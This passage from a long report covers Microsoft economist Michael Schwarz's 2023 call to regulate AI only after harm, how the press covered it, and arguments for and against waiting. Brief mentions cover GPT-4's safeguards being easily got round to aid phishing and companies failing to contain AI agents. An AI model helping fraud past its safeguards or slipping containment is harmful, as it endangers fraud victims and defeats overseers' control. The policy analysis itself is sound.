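# Reaction to Michael Schwarz's call to regulate AI only after harm

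## What Michael Schwarz said and how the press reported it

On 3 May 2023 Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, told a panel at the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in Geneva that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence until it causes meaningful harm. News outlets in several countries reported the remarks the same day. Most led with his warning that "bad actors" would use AI to do real damage, and some left out his advice to wait.

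Schwarz specializes in markets and prices. According to his Microsoft biography page, *Michael Schwarz*, he runs an office of economists and data scientists that forecasts demand, helps price products such as Windows and designs marketplaces. The office also works on antitrust questions and helps the sales staff deal with governments. Before Microsoft he was chief economist of Google Cloud, and before that he headed economics research at Yahoo!, where he worked on reserve prices for search advertising auctions. The page does not list AI policy among his duties, which is some reason not to read his Geneva remarks as a statement of company policy.

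The panel was about business, not regulation. According to the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* page, it was titled "Growth Hotspots: Harnessing the Generative AI Revolution", and its topic was how generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images on request) would affect industries and how leaders could gain from it. CNN anchor Zain Asher moderated. Schwarz spoke alongside two technology executives, Nicole Sahin and Mihir Shukla, and an Armenian deputy minister, Gevorg Mantashyan.

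OpenAI had released ChatGPT the November before the panel. Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in January and built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. CNBC's report on the panel, preserved as Newsio's *Microsoft economist warns of A.I. election interference from 'bad actors'* (2023), cites a Wells Fargo estimate that the partnership could bring Microsoft up to $30 billion a year in new revenue. *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'* (Prakash, 2023), published in Fortune, reports that more than 25,000 people had signed a March open letter urging developers to stop work on the most advanced systems for six months. Two days before the panel, the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems who had just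 left Google. Hinton said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing them.

The Taipei Times (2023) noted that the digital ministers of the G7 countries had backed "risk-based" regulation the week before, and that EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act. US Vice President Kamala Harris was to meet the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic the day after the panel.

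Schwarz's advice amounts to ex post regulation of AI, meaning rules or liability that respond to harm after it has occurred. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through rules such as licences, testing duties or design standards. His advice is also much closer to permissionless innovation than to the precautionary principle. Permissionless innovation is the view that society should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear. The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is proof. Schwarz does not use any of these terms in the published quotations.

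### The argument

The technology site The Sociable published the fullest account of the remarks, *We shouldn't regulate AI until we see meaningful harm* (2023), the day after the panel. Where its quotations overlap with CNBC's and Fortune's, they match almost word for word, which is a reason to trust it on the passages those outlets left out.

Schwarz began by saying of AI, "Clearly, we have to regulate it." The difficulty, he said, was to do so without throwing out the baby with the bathwater, so he did not want to start from "abstract principles". He said that as an economist he liked efficiency, and that the law should therefore wait "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening", as opposed to "imaginary scenarios". This report calls his position the wait-for-harm rule.

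Asher, who seemed taken aback according to The Sociable, asked, "You mean, wait until we see harm before we regulate it?" Schwarz said yes, arguing that nobody could predict where the problems would be, or whether there would be any.

He then compared AI to cars. Governments first required driver's licences after "many dozens of people" had died in accidents, he said, and they were right to wait that long. If they had required licences when the first two cars were on the road, he said, "We would have completely screwed up that regulation." He argued that lawmakers who have seen no accidents do not know what a licence should test for, so an early rule is likely to be bad even if a good one is eventually needed. Some harm has to happen, Schwarz said, "so that we see what is the real problem".

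Schwarz then asked whether anybody had yet suffered "at least a thousand dollars" of damage, and thought it absurd to regulate on a planet of eight billion people if nobody had. Waiting because the damage is small is different from waiting because nobody understands it yet, since a harm could be well understood but too small to bother with, and a large one could be coming that nobody understands.

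It is hard to tell from these remarks how much harm Schwarz would require before regulating. He spoke of "meaningful harm", "real harm" and "at least a little bit of harm". Taken literally, a single successful fraud would meet his thousand-dollar threshold, whereas in the licence example lawmakers wait until dozens of people have died. His rule could therefore mean waiting very little or a good deal, depending on which example one follows.

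Schwarz also proposed a cost-benefit test. Once real harm has appeared, he argued, lawmakers should adopt a rule only if the harm it would prevent is greater than the benefit it would block. In his example, a rule that prevents a thousand dollars of harm but blocks a million dollars of benefit fails the test.

The cost-benefit test does not require lawmakers to wait for harm. They could estimate *H* before any harm occurred, as a probability multiplied by a loss, and pass a rule then if the estimate exceeded *B*. Schwarz's claim to Asher that the problems cannot be predicted would rule this out, but someone who thinks at least some of them can be predicted could accept the whole test and still reject waiting.

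Schwarz was "quite confident" that bad actors would use AI and that it would cause real damage, and he named spammers and people who want to manipulate elections. He called worries about AI taking jobs "paranoid" and said people should worry much more about misuse, because "breaking is much easier than building". These predictions are in some tension with the reply to Asher. The most charitable reading is probably that one can foresee the kind of misuse without knowing the particular problem a rule would have to fix, which is also how the licence analogy works. But he did not say this explicitly in any of the published quotations.

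Only Bloomberg reported a further objection. In *AI 'will cause real damage,' Microsoft chief economist warns*, Baschuk writes that Schwarz cautioned policymakers against directly regulating training sets, the data AI systems learn from. Schwarz said that would be "pretty disastrous", and that if Congress were to make such decisions, "good luck to us". Unlike his other objections, this one concerns what lawmakers are competent to decide, and it would presumably still apply after harm had occurred.

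Baschuk also quotes Schwarz as saying that AI, like every technology before it, changes nothing in the short run and everything in the long run. If that is right, waiting to regulate is less risky, because lawmakers would have time to see the harms emerge. Schwarz does not make this argument in the quoted remarks, though it would have helped his case.

### The coverage

Bloomberg's story was the first, or one of the first, to reach readers. The Bloomberg Law version, *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023), is time-stamped 8:46 UTC, mid-morning in Geneva. The story circulated under that headline and the one about "real damage", and both present Schwarz as giving a warning. His advice to wait comes in the third paragraph and is mostly paraphrased, with only the words "clearly" and "real harm" in quotation marks. The story omits the licence analogy, the thousand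 dollars and Asher's question. It includes the cost-benefit test, but the main quotation stops at "less important", leaving out the words about harm prevented that complete the comparison in The Sociable's transcript.

Other papers reprinted Bloomberg's story. TechCentral in South Africa ran it under the "bad actors" headline, and the Taipei Times ran a longer version with background on the G7 and the EU. Outlets that based their own reports on Bloomberg's had only a paraphrase of the central claim, and they handled it in different ways.

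The Washington Examiner's *AI will cause 'real damage' in hands of bad actors* put Schwarz's warning in its headline and also reported his advice that lawmakers should not regulate the technology until it does "real harm". Fox Business' *Microsoft executive warns AI will cause 'real damage' in the wrong hands* reported similar advice, which it credited to Bloomberg, but said Schwarz wants lawmakers to wait until there is "a clear threat". A threat comes before harm, so a law passed in response to a clear threat would be ex ante regulation, which Schwarz had argued against.

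Three outlets left out Schwarz's advice to regulate AI only after it had caused harm. Business Insider's *AI will cause real damage when it falls into the wrong hands* reported that he wanted AI regulated but cautioned against rules that got in the way of its benefits. A Dow Jones report, which ran as Morningstar's *AI Could 'Cause Real Damage', says Microsoft's Chief Economist* (2023), said he welcomed regulation but urged lawmakers to "tread carefully". At Fortune, Prakash's headline combined Schwarz's warning with a comparison to cars. Both Fortune and Dow Jones reported his hope that AI would never become as deadly as the internal combustion engine, but left out his comparison with driver's licences, which was about when to legislate.

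These three all printed the quotation that begins "Once we see real harm, we have to ask ourselves", so it would be unfair to say they hid Schwarz's position. A careful reader could work out from the first five words that he meant the asking to come after the harm. But none of them pointed this out, and a reader who took "once" for a figure of speech would think he had asked for well-balanced regulation soon.

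Asia Business Daily's *"AI, Clearly Used by Villains" MS Economist Emphasizes Need for Regulation*, a Korean report that names Fortune as a source, presented Schwarz's remarks as a call for regulation. It includes his view that the social benefits of any rules should outweigh their costs, but omits his argument for waiting until AI has caused harm. The headline is close to the opposite of what he told Asher.

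CNBC's report, as Newsio carries it, is about election interference and does not mention Schwarz's view of regulation. Neowin's *Microsoft's head economist thinks AI could pose a big threat* followed CNBC's report. The World Economic Forum's own round-up, *Growth Summit 2023* (Whiting, 2023), was more optimistic. It opened with Schwarz's line "If we play it right, we'll all be better off" and mentioned that panellists had discussed the need for regulation, but not what Schwarz had said about it.

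Hinton's interview probably had a good deal to do with the press's focus on Schwarz's warning. An executive at a company with billions invested in AI was conceding in public that the technology would do damage, two days after Hinton, one of the field's most eminent researchers, had said much the same. An economist advising against early regulation was a more familiar story. Dow Jones mentioned Hinton in the line under its headline. Prakash wrote that Schwarz's warning echoed Hinton's "to a point", but that the two differed on jobs.

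A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company was optimistic about AI and expected it to solve more problems than it created, but that whoever makes such a technology "must also ensure that the technology is used responsibly". Business Insider printed a longer version of the statement, which adds that everyone building, deploying and using AI shares "a collective obligation" to act responsibly. The statement does not mention regulation, so in it Microsoft neither backed Schwarz's call to regulate AI only after harm nor distanced itself from it.

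Unlike the others in this group, The Sociable made the advice to wait its headline and quoted the reasoning at length. Tim Hinchliffe, who edits the site and wrote the article, says in his biography there that he covers policies from "unelected globalists", among others. A site with that outlook had its own reasons for picking the most provocative sentence spoken at a World Economic Forum event, but that sentence was also the one that mattered most for policy.

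The Sociable returned to the subject in January 2024, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the forum's Davos meeting that companies must think about a technology's unintended consequences alongside its benefits, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". The site said this contradicted Schwarz. The two men did recommend opposite attitudes toward harms that have not happened yet, but Nadella was talking about what companies owe the public when they design products, and Schwarz about when legislatures should act, so a person could consistently believe both.

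### Readers on Slashdot

*AI 'Will Cause Real Damage,' Microsoft Chief Economist Warns* (2023) reproduced the opening of Bloomberg's report on Slashdot, a site where people working in technology comment on news. The post drew 113 comments, which give some evidence of how readers took the story.

A commenter with the username HBI predicted that Microsoft would use AI regulation "as a cudgel to bash competitors". HBI compared this to the company's internal training, which HBI claimed had long stressed that Microsoft complied with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and that its rivals did not. In HBI's view, Microsoft had learnt from its antitrust case and would now turn government rules to its own advantage. Another user asked how an American company was supposed to have shaped a European law. MBGMorden argued more generally that a firm can keep a monopoly by persuading the government that its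 product is useful but so dangerous that only "qualified" people should handle it, and gave the example of Pan Am, which in the late 1940s wanted to be the only American airline on international routes.

HBI attacked Microsoft for wanting regulation, though the company's chief economist had advised lawmakers that same day to put regulation off. The headline may well be part of the reason, but the Slashdot item did include the advice to wait, at the end of its first paragraph. An old distrust of Microsoft would explain the comment about as well.

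Other commenters did address Schwarz's proposal to wait for harm. One paraphrased him as asking for time to profit from a dangerous product before anyone imposed precautions, and drew a comparison with the makers of mercury-treated hats, radium clock dials and cigarettes. Another rewrote the cost-benefit test, replacing "society" with "corporations". These comments were a small minority, as were complaints about regulation being used as a weapon. Most of the thread was about jobs, inequality and universal basic income, with a long argument about gun control in the middle, and many comments were about AI in general rather than Schwarz's remarks.

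Bjarnason (2023), a web developer writing from Iceland, saw the other headline and had the other complaint. In *We Shouldn't Regulate AI Until We See Meaningful Harm*, a note that took its title from the advice to wait, Bjarnason remarked that the technology industry's talk about AI was getting "more unhinged by the day". Two readers are too few to prove anything about headlines, though their complaints differed in the way one would expect.

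HBI's suspicion fits Microsoft's official position better than it fits Schwarz. Fortune's *Microsoft* (2023) reported that the company's president called for a new US agency to regulate advanced AI three weeks after the panel. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in the institute's *How Google and Microsoft's push for regulation could stifle competition* that the kind of regime Microsoft and OpenAI wanted would "crush" new entrants.

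## The case for regulating only after harm

No economist or policy writer seems to have defended Schwarz by name. Several have argued for something close to his rule of waiting for harm before regulating, without mentioning him. Some did so before the Geneva panel and others as late as July 2026. Most of them work at American think tanks that favour free markets.

### Why early rules might go wrong

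Like Schwarz's reply to Asher, the argument starts with the claim that nobody can predict what the problems will be. Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, explains why this might be truer of AI than of other products. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, she compares AI with a new medicine. The people a medicine could hurt are mostly those who take it, and its maker has already tested for unsafe doses. A language model may include software from elsewhere and end up in products its developer knows nothing about, so a regulator does not know whom to protect, or from what. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), borrows a related point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that much of what lawmakers would need to know is scattered among people in particular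 places and no legislature can collect it.

Regulators who cannot foresee the problem will probably regulate the wrong one. Howell's example is an early rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of a car. Lawmakers knew that speed and runaway horses hurt people, so they limited speed, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learnt to watch for the flag instead of the car, and were unprepared for faster cars once the flags were gone. This illustrates the point better than Schwarz's example of driver's licences, because lawmakers actually adopted the flag rule early, while Schwarz had to imagine a bad early licence.

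The flag did go away, though, which weakens the next step in the argument, that bad early rules last. Dickinson expects them to last because changing a regulation now takes so much procedure that agencies avoid it, a problem known in administrative law as "ossification". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute gives an example in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023). A US law of 1970 requires environmental impact statements for major federal projects. The statements were a few pages long at first, but now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Thierer brings this up because some academics want to model audits of AI systems on that law. Slow procedures would also delay a rule that lawmakers wanted after harm had appeared, so ossification favours waiting only if a bad early rule does more harm than a good rule that comes late.

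Early rules may also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Thierer cites a European Commission estimate that the quality management system required by the EU's AI Act would cost a firm roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. Microsoft could easily afford this, but it might put a start-up out of business. Dickinson cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another, said it lacked the means to comply. But social media was about twenty years old when Mississippi passed the law, so this was not an early rule. Fixed compliance costs favour large firms whenever a rule is introduced, so they are at least as much a reason to make rules cheap to comply with as to delay them.

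Early regulation can also block benefits that nobody ever sees. Thierer writes that in 1959 an economist proposed at a hearing of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that the government auction radio spectrum, and people there laughed at him. The FCC did not hold auctions until the 1990s. Thierer thinks a great deal was lost through the delay but concedes that nobody can know how much sooner wireless markets would have developed. Schwarz's cost-benefit test faces the same difficulty, because the benefits a rule blocks would have to include products nobody has invented. People who say the harms of AI are unforeseeable cannot be very confident about the size of its unforeseeable benefits either. Howell, who is more even-handed than most on this point, calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing."

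Defenders of waiting deny that it would leave AI without any law, which would be reckless. James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Howell, listed consumer protection law, product recalls, negligence and product liability, all of which already apply to AI. Dickinson makes the same point with the phrase "Fraud is still fraud," and thinks judges applying general principles case by case will usually do better than a new statute. Howell also cited a Stanford count of 123 incidents in 2023 in which AI caused harm, and called this an infinitesimal share of all uses. It probably is, although the count omits unreported incidents. Still, someone who applied Schwarz's thousand-dollar threshold literally might conclude from Howell's figure that there had already been enough harm to justify regulation.

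### Thierer's permissionless innovation

Thierer has argued for permissionless innovation for much of his 34-year career in think tanks. He calls the precautionary principle the "mother, may I" approach to policy, according to R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. His 2023 study, published two months before the Geneva panel, treats the choice between the two approaches as one of legal defaults. Under the precautionary principle, the law presumes a new AI product guilty until its maker proves it innocent, while under permissionless innovation, the law presumes it innocent until proven guilty.

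Most of Thierer's evidence comes from the history of American communications. For much of the twentieth century the FCC decided who could broadcast and what services a telephone company could offer. In the 1950s, Thierer writes, its licensing policy kept the DuMont company from building a fourth national television network, and viewers didn't get one until Fox arrived thirty years later. Computing, by contrast, was "born free", and Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a computer or a program. In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the internet to business and said the private sector should lead. By 2021 the digital economy made up 10.3% of US output.

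The internet's history offers some support for regulating only after harm, but it does not isolate the effect of the policy. Howell, who is on Thierer's side, points out that the internet came out of a national security project whose engineers had tested it in a controlled setting, and suspects that this made people trust it more. AI has no such past. Thierer also gives great credit to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. If it was as important as he says, the internet boomed partly because the law protected companies from lawsuits after harm as well as from permit requirements before it. That makes the internet a poor precedent for telling people they can rely on the courts.

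Thierer treats permissionless innovation as a default with exceptions, and he says AI will need some safeguards. He does not object to developers checking their systems for bad effects before release, provided the law does not compel it. He prefers "soft law", meaning standards, codes of conduct, voluntary audits and official guidance without the force of law, and he considers the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk a good example. R Street Institute's *How to avoid federal over-regulation of artificial intelligence* contrasts this approach with a regulator modelled on those for nuclear power and drugs. According to a commentary excerpted in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would make an exception for binding rules when a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", but otherwise let experiments go ahead. He rejects "regulation by hypothesis",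 his phrase for basing policy on worst cases without weighing the downsides of the rule.

### Cochrane's examples from history

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published the broadest version of the case in an essay subtitled "Just Relax". It appeared in a volume on AI and democracy that Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024) describes as a project of the university's Digital Economy Lab. In passages quoted by the blogger chandsooran in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane gives examples from movable type to Twitter and argues that no commentator has ever correctly predicted what a new technology would do to society. He says that even with hindsight, people don't agree on whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

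He gives several examples of societies that stopped a technology out of fear and suffered for it. China's emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430, when their ships were far larger than any in Europe, and Europeans took their place. Europe has all but banned genetically modified food. Regulators in the 1970s stifled nuclear power because of small doses of radiation, which made climate change worse. He also says that the Bush administration banned research on new embryonic stem cell lines in 2001, although it actually denied that research federal money. He contrasts these with looms, cars and aeroplanes, whose dangerous side effects people dealt with as they came up. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for a Boeing 737 without putting an end to air travel. Schwarz makes nearly the same point about licensing the first two cars.

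Some of the examples do not fit the argument very well. Cochrane says the emperors banned the voyages because they foresaw that merchants would threaten their power, so they seem to have predicted the social effects quite accurately and disliked them. He lists nuclear power both as a technology that fear held back and as one whose dangers people handled as they emerged. To show that people worry about the wrong things, he says that a human-engineered virus almost certainly caused the recent pandemic, and that research on making viruses more dangerous was "the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus is disputed, but if he is right, waiting for harm before regulating that research meant waiting for a pandemic.

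Cochrane also expects regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. He says large technology companies are already using fear about safety to hold back start-ups and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. His alternative is competition, the rule of law, and institutions that "detect and remedy problems as they occur". The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints this passage. Eugene Volokh, a law scholar and Hoover colleague who also contributed to the volume, recommended the essay but said he was "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane.

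### Ball, Sinofsky and the economists' letter

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects extremely powerful AI soon, which is unusual among sceptics of regulation. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90%. He still wants lawmakers to hold off on big steps, because an early law shapes what companies build and which institutions exist, and so makes some later choices much harder.

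Ball's example is open-source AI. He worries that one company could become so rich and powerful that the public could not control it, and thinks freely available models might prevent this. A law written mainly out of fear of rogue AI could damage open source and help bring about the concentration of power he fears. But he also says that open source may turn out to be a terrible idea. He does not know, and he thinks legislators don't either. This argument from uncertainty is probably the best case for waiting, because it does not depend on AI being fairly safe.

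He has also changed his mind about particular bills, opposing California's AI regulation bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supporting its successor, SB 53, in 2025. No disaster had happened in between, but the new capabilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, had impressed him.

The largest recent challenge to regulating only after harm is a short letter, "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and technology figures published on 13 July 2026. They included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Deutscher's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they ask economists,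 policymakers and technology leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI". The letter doesn't specify which ones, and the economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign for that reason, as he explains in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026).

Cochrane wrote "You must be kidding" on X, Axios reported. On a Cato Institute podcast the following week, he said that economists who want a regulation should document a market failure and show that the regulation would fix it, and that the signatories had done neither. He suspected the AI companies of wanting protection, because a firm that has spent $100 billion on a model that will be out of date within months has a strong reason to keep competitors out. He also objected to making companies get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, which some signatories favour. He said that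 chatbots are a means of communication, and that officials with a veto over them would start by testing what they say about politics.

Both sides accept that nobody knows what AI will do. Anton Korinek, one of the letter's organizers, told Lichtenberg (2026), "We are driving in the fog". He sees this uncertainty as a reason to prepare, whereas Cochrane sees it as a reason for governments not to intervene. Schwarz's argument therefore needs more than its starting point, that we can't foresee the problems. It also depends on the claim that acting in ignorance usually does more damage than waiting, and the historical examples have to support that claim.

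Cochrane's main point about jobs was that the harm had not shown up. US unemployment was 4.1%, he said, and "You have to wait and see." His host, Ryan Bourne, mentioned Stanford research that had found an apparent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane replied that many graduates are badly prepared for work, which would not obviously explain why the fall was in those occupations. Bourne added that the research did not prove AI was the cause. The exchange suggests that a government that waits for harm could face a long argument over whether harm has occurred.

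Two weeks after the letter, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, took Schwarz's side, again without mentioning him. According to the summary of Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Steven Sinofsky*, he thinks governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. The podcast belongs to a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has money at stake.

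### What each of them would wait for

These writers are often grouped together as opponents of early regulation, but they make at least three different claims:

- **No AI-specific rules yet.** General law is enough for now, or nobody understands the technology well enough to write anything better.
- **No rules without evidence.** Lawmakers need good reason to think a particular problem is real, but the evidence could come from a test or a near miss.
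- **No rules without observed harm.** Somebody has to get hurt first.

Sinofsky holds the first view. Dickinson holds a stronger version of it, that new technology should rarely lead to new law at all. Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, which puts him with those who ask for evidence, at least on binding rules. The law professor John McGinnis has similarly argued that regulation should wait until regulators know more.

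Ball also asks for evidence, but he accepts some rules well before harm occurs. In government, he worked on rules requiring companies that make genetic material to screen their customers and orders, so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus. He told Wiblin that governments are best placed to handle unlikely but catastrophic risks, which markets and insurance may handle badly.

It is less clear whether Cochrane would wait for harm before regulating. His essay asks for "a concrete understanding of the problems", and an economist could document a market failure before anyone was hurt. On the podcast, though, he said there was no need to act before seeing the effects on jobs, which is Schwarz's position applied to the labour market.

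Schwarz makes the strictest of the three claims. He wanted to see actual harm before regulating, so a convincing test result would not be enough. The closest to his view is the Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation*, which would have society step in "only if actual harm to others is proven". The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* similarly objects to rules that respond to "proposed rather than actual harms". But Schwarz is less hostile to regulation than Dickinson, who would usually leave the matter to the courts even after harm had appeared. Schwarz would then accept a new rule if it passed his cost-benefit test.

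## The case against waiting for harm

Few people answered Schwarz directly, and those who did wrote very little. Bjarnason's remark about an "unhinged" industry, posted on 11 May 2023, was a single sentence with no argument.

A reader named Clive Robinson gave an argument the next day, in the comments on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023). The post was about an essay that compares AI to management consultants, and Robinson brought up Schwarz while complaining about consultants and the firms that hire them. Robinson wrote that if Schwarz cares about an individual losing $1,000, Schwarz must think it fine for a billion people to lose $999 each, a total of $999 billion, especially if Microsoft gets half the money.

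Whether this is fair depends on which of Schwarz's sentences one relies on. In The Sociable's transcript, he first asks whether "anybody" has suffered a thousand dollars of damage, which sounds like a threshold for each person. He then talks about a planet with "not even a thousand dollars of damage", which sounds like a total. Robinson's case would exceed that total almost a billion times over. Schwarz was probably speaking loosely and would not have defended the per-person threshold.

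Robinson was still right that people can overlook a harm when each victim loses only a little. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, warns against repeating the mistakes that left social media and search engines without regulation "for decades". Abiri is concerned about a loss of trust in the institutions that help people tell reliable information from unreliable information. No one can point to a specific sum they lost this way, so a government waiting for a clear victim could wait a very long time.

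No writer on AI risk seems to have answered Schwarz by name. The fuller arguments against waiting for harm come from people who were not replying to him, some of whom wrote years later.

### Waiting for a harm one expects

If Schwarz was right that AI would cause real damage, waiting meant letting some people suffer harm that lawmakers had foreseen. He more or less accepted this, since he wanted some harm to occur first so that the problem would be clear. In effect, everyone else learns from what happens to the first victims, who are unlikely to be the people who profit from the technology.

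A month before the panel, Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, foresaw the same harms and feared digital manipulation would make the 2024 US election a "train wreck".

Lawmakers can foresee misuse, though, without knowing which new rule would prevent it or whether they need one. In a statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer, the policy analyst Jennifer Huddleston advised lawmakers to ask where the harm occurs, often in a bad actor's use of the tool, and whether existing law already deals with it.

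Existing law works less well when a fraudster is abroad and out of reach, or when the developer could have made the fraud harder at little cost. By mid-May, there was also specific evidence that AI could aid fraud. In *AI #12*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz described a paper by Julian Hazell showing that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could help someone run a large-scale phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Users could easily get around the model's safeguards by wording their requests carefully. Lawmakers could have learned a good deal about the problem from Hazell's paper without waiting for someone to be harmed.

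The evidence from elections is more favorable to Schwarz. *AI + Elections*, by the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, says that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) and disinformation had already affected elections in Bangladesh, Slovakia and Chicago, as well as the Republican presidential primary. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* is, as its title suggests, skeptical of the alarm. It compares predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" with the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. People who worried about deepfakes in 2023 were right that deepfakes would appear but seem to have overestimated their effect. A strict law written in spring 2023 to protect the 2024 election might well have targeted the wrong problem.

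### Harm before May 2023

When Schwarz asked whether anybody had suffered a thousand dollars of damage from AI, somebody already had. In 2019 criminals telephoned the head of a British energy company, imitated his boss's voice, and persuaded him to transfer €220,000. The company's insurer believed they had used AI to clone the voice. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Schwarz's panel was about generative AI, so the car may not count, but the cloned voice probably should.

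Brewminate's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk and the Needed Safeguards* describes a fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft to help Ukraine. Its makers acknowledged that it was a deepfake, but others shared it without saying so, and a misleading tweet about it got more than 8 million views. Another deepfake showed Senator Elizabeth Warren arguing that Republicans should not be allowed to vote in 2024. It would be hard to show that either video cost anyone a thousand dollars or changed a vote. Schwarz's threshold would therefore miss some of the harms he himself predicted.

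If we take Schwarz's threshold literally, AI met it about four years before he proposed it. He could reply that he meant enough harm to reveal a pattern, and that one fraud doesn't reveal much. That is reasonable, but it replaces a number with a judgement, so anyone who wants to delay regulation can keep saying that the pattern isn't clear yet.

The European Union has tried to define serious harm from AI in law. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the act counts an incident as "serious" if, among other things, it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such an incident must be reported to the authorities, but it does not trigger new law. LawAI also points out a flaw in the definition. The drafters wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose,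 then reused it without adapting it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out.

Schwarz's proposal depends on reporting because lawmakers cannot respond to harm they have not heard about. After recent cases in which companies failed to contain their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports from the companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. A duty to report is a form of ex ante regulation, since companies have to set up the reporting before anything goes wrong, but someone who agrees with Schwarz still has a good reason to support it.

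After Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 following months of conversations with a chatbot, lawmakers did something close to what Schwarz recommended. Discourse Magazine reports that a California senator cited the death when introducing a bill requiring chatbots to carry a warning that they are not human. A New York senator sponsored a bill requiring similar warnings, and the senator's office said an update to it reflected the senator's concern over the case. Legislators in Connecticut and Texas also brought up Setzer in debates on broader AI bills.

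The harm probably did not show legislators what the real problem was, though on Schwarz's theory it should have. A warning label helps people who think they are talking to a human, but someone can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become dependent on it. A shocking death also puts legislators under pressure to act quickly, which makes careful drafting harder. Waiting gives them more evidence, but they may not use it well.

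### The history of driver's licences

The Paris police required drivers to hold a certificate of competence from 1893, when there were very few motor cars anywhere. That is very close to licensing the first two cars, which Schwarz thought would obviously go wrong. The requirement does not seem to have done much damage. France was the world's leading car maker when it extended the rule to the whole country in 1899. However, one rule in one city proves little about early regulation in general.

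Britain fits his account better in some ways. A car killed a pedestrian, Bridget Driscoll, in London in 1896, and Parliament introduced licences with the Motor Car Act of 1903. The first American states to require them, Massachusetts and Missouri, did so in the same year. But British drivers got a licence by paying five shillings and did not have to show that they could drive. Britain did not make tests compulsory for new drivers until 1935, when more than 7,000 people a year were dying on its roads.

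Schwarz assumes that regulation will follow once harm has shown what is wrong. In Britain it followed very slowly, with thirty years between the driving licence of 1903 and the driving test. That delay shows that a government can have all the evidence it needs and still not act. A defender of Schwarz could say that the 1903 licence was an empty rule because lawmakers didn't yet know what to test for. The defender may be right, but lawmakers could have asked drivers to steer and stop, as the French did.

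Cars are only one possible precedent. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, call "technology first, then regulation" the received wisdom of Western policy, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked readers to imagine waiting for a disaster before regulating nuclear power stations. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that AI companies should set reasonable boundaries before governments regulated, the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether Schmidt would also let biotech companies sell drugs without official approval.

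Tegmark's comparison did not persuade everyone who shared his fears. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replying that he would support selling drugs that way. Mowshowitz himself calls AI "a special case" and thinks it is usually foolish to treat other technologies the way he wants governments to treat AI. Both men accept much of the case against early regulation but make an exception for AI because they think it might kill everyone.

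### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for waiting depends heavily on the first harm being small enough to learn from. A car crash kills a few people, and everyone else can then change the law. The precautionary principle is meant for situations where the first harm might be too large for that.

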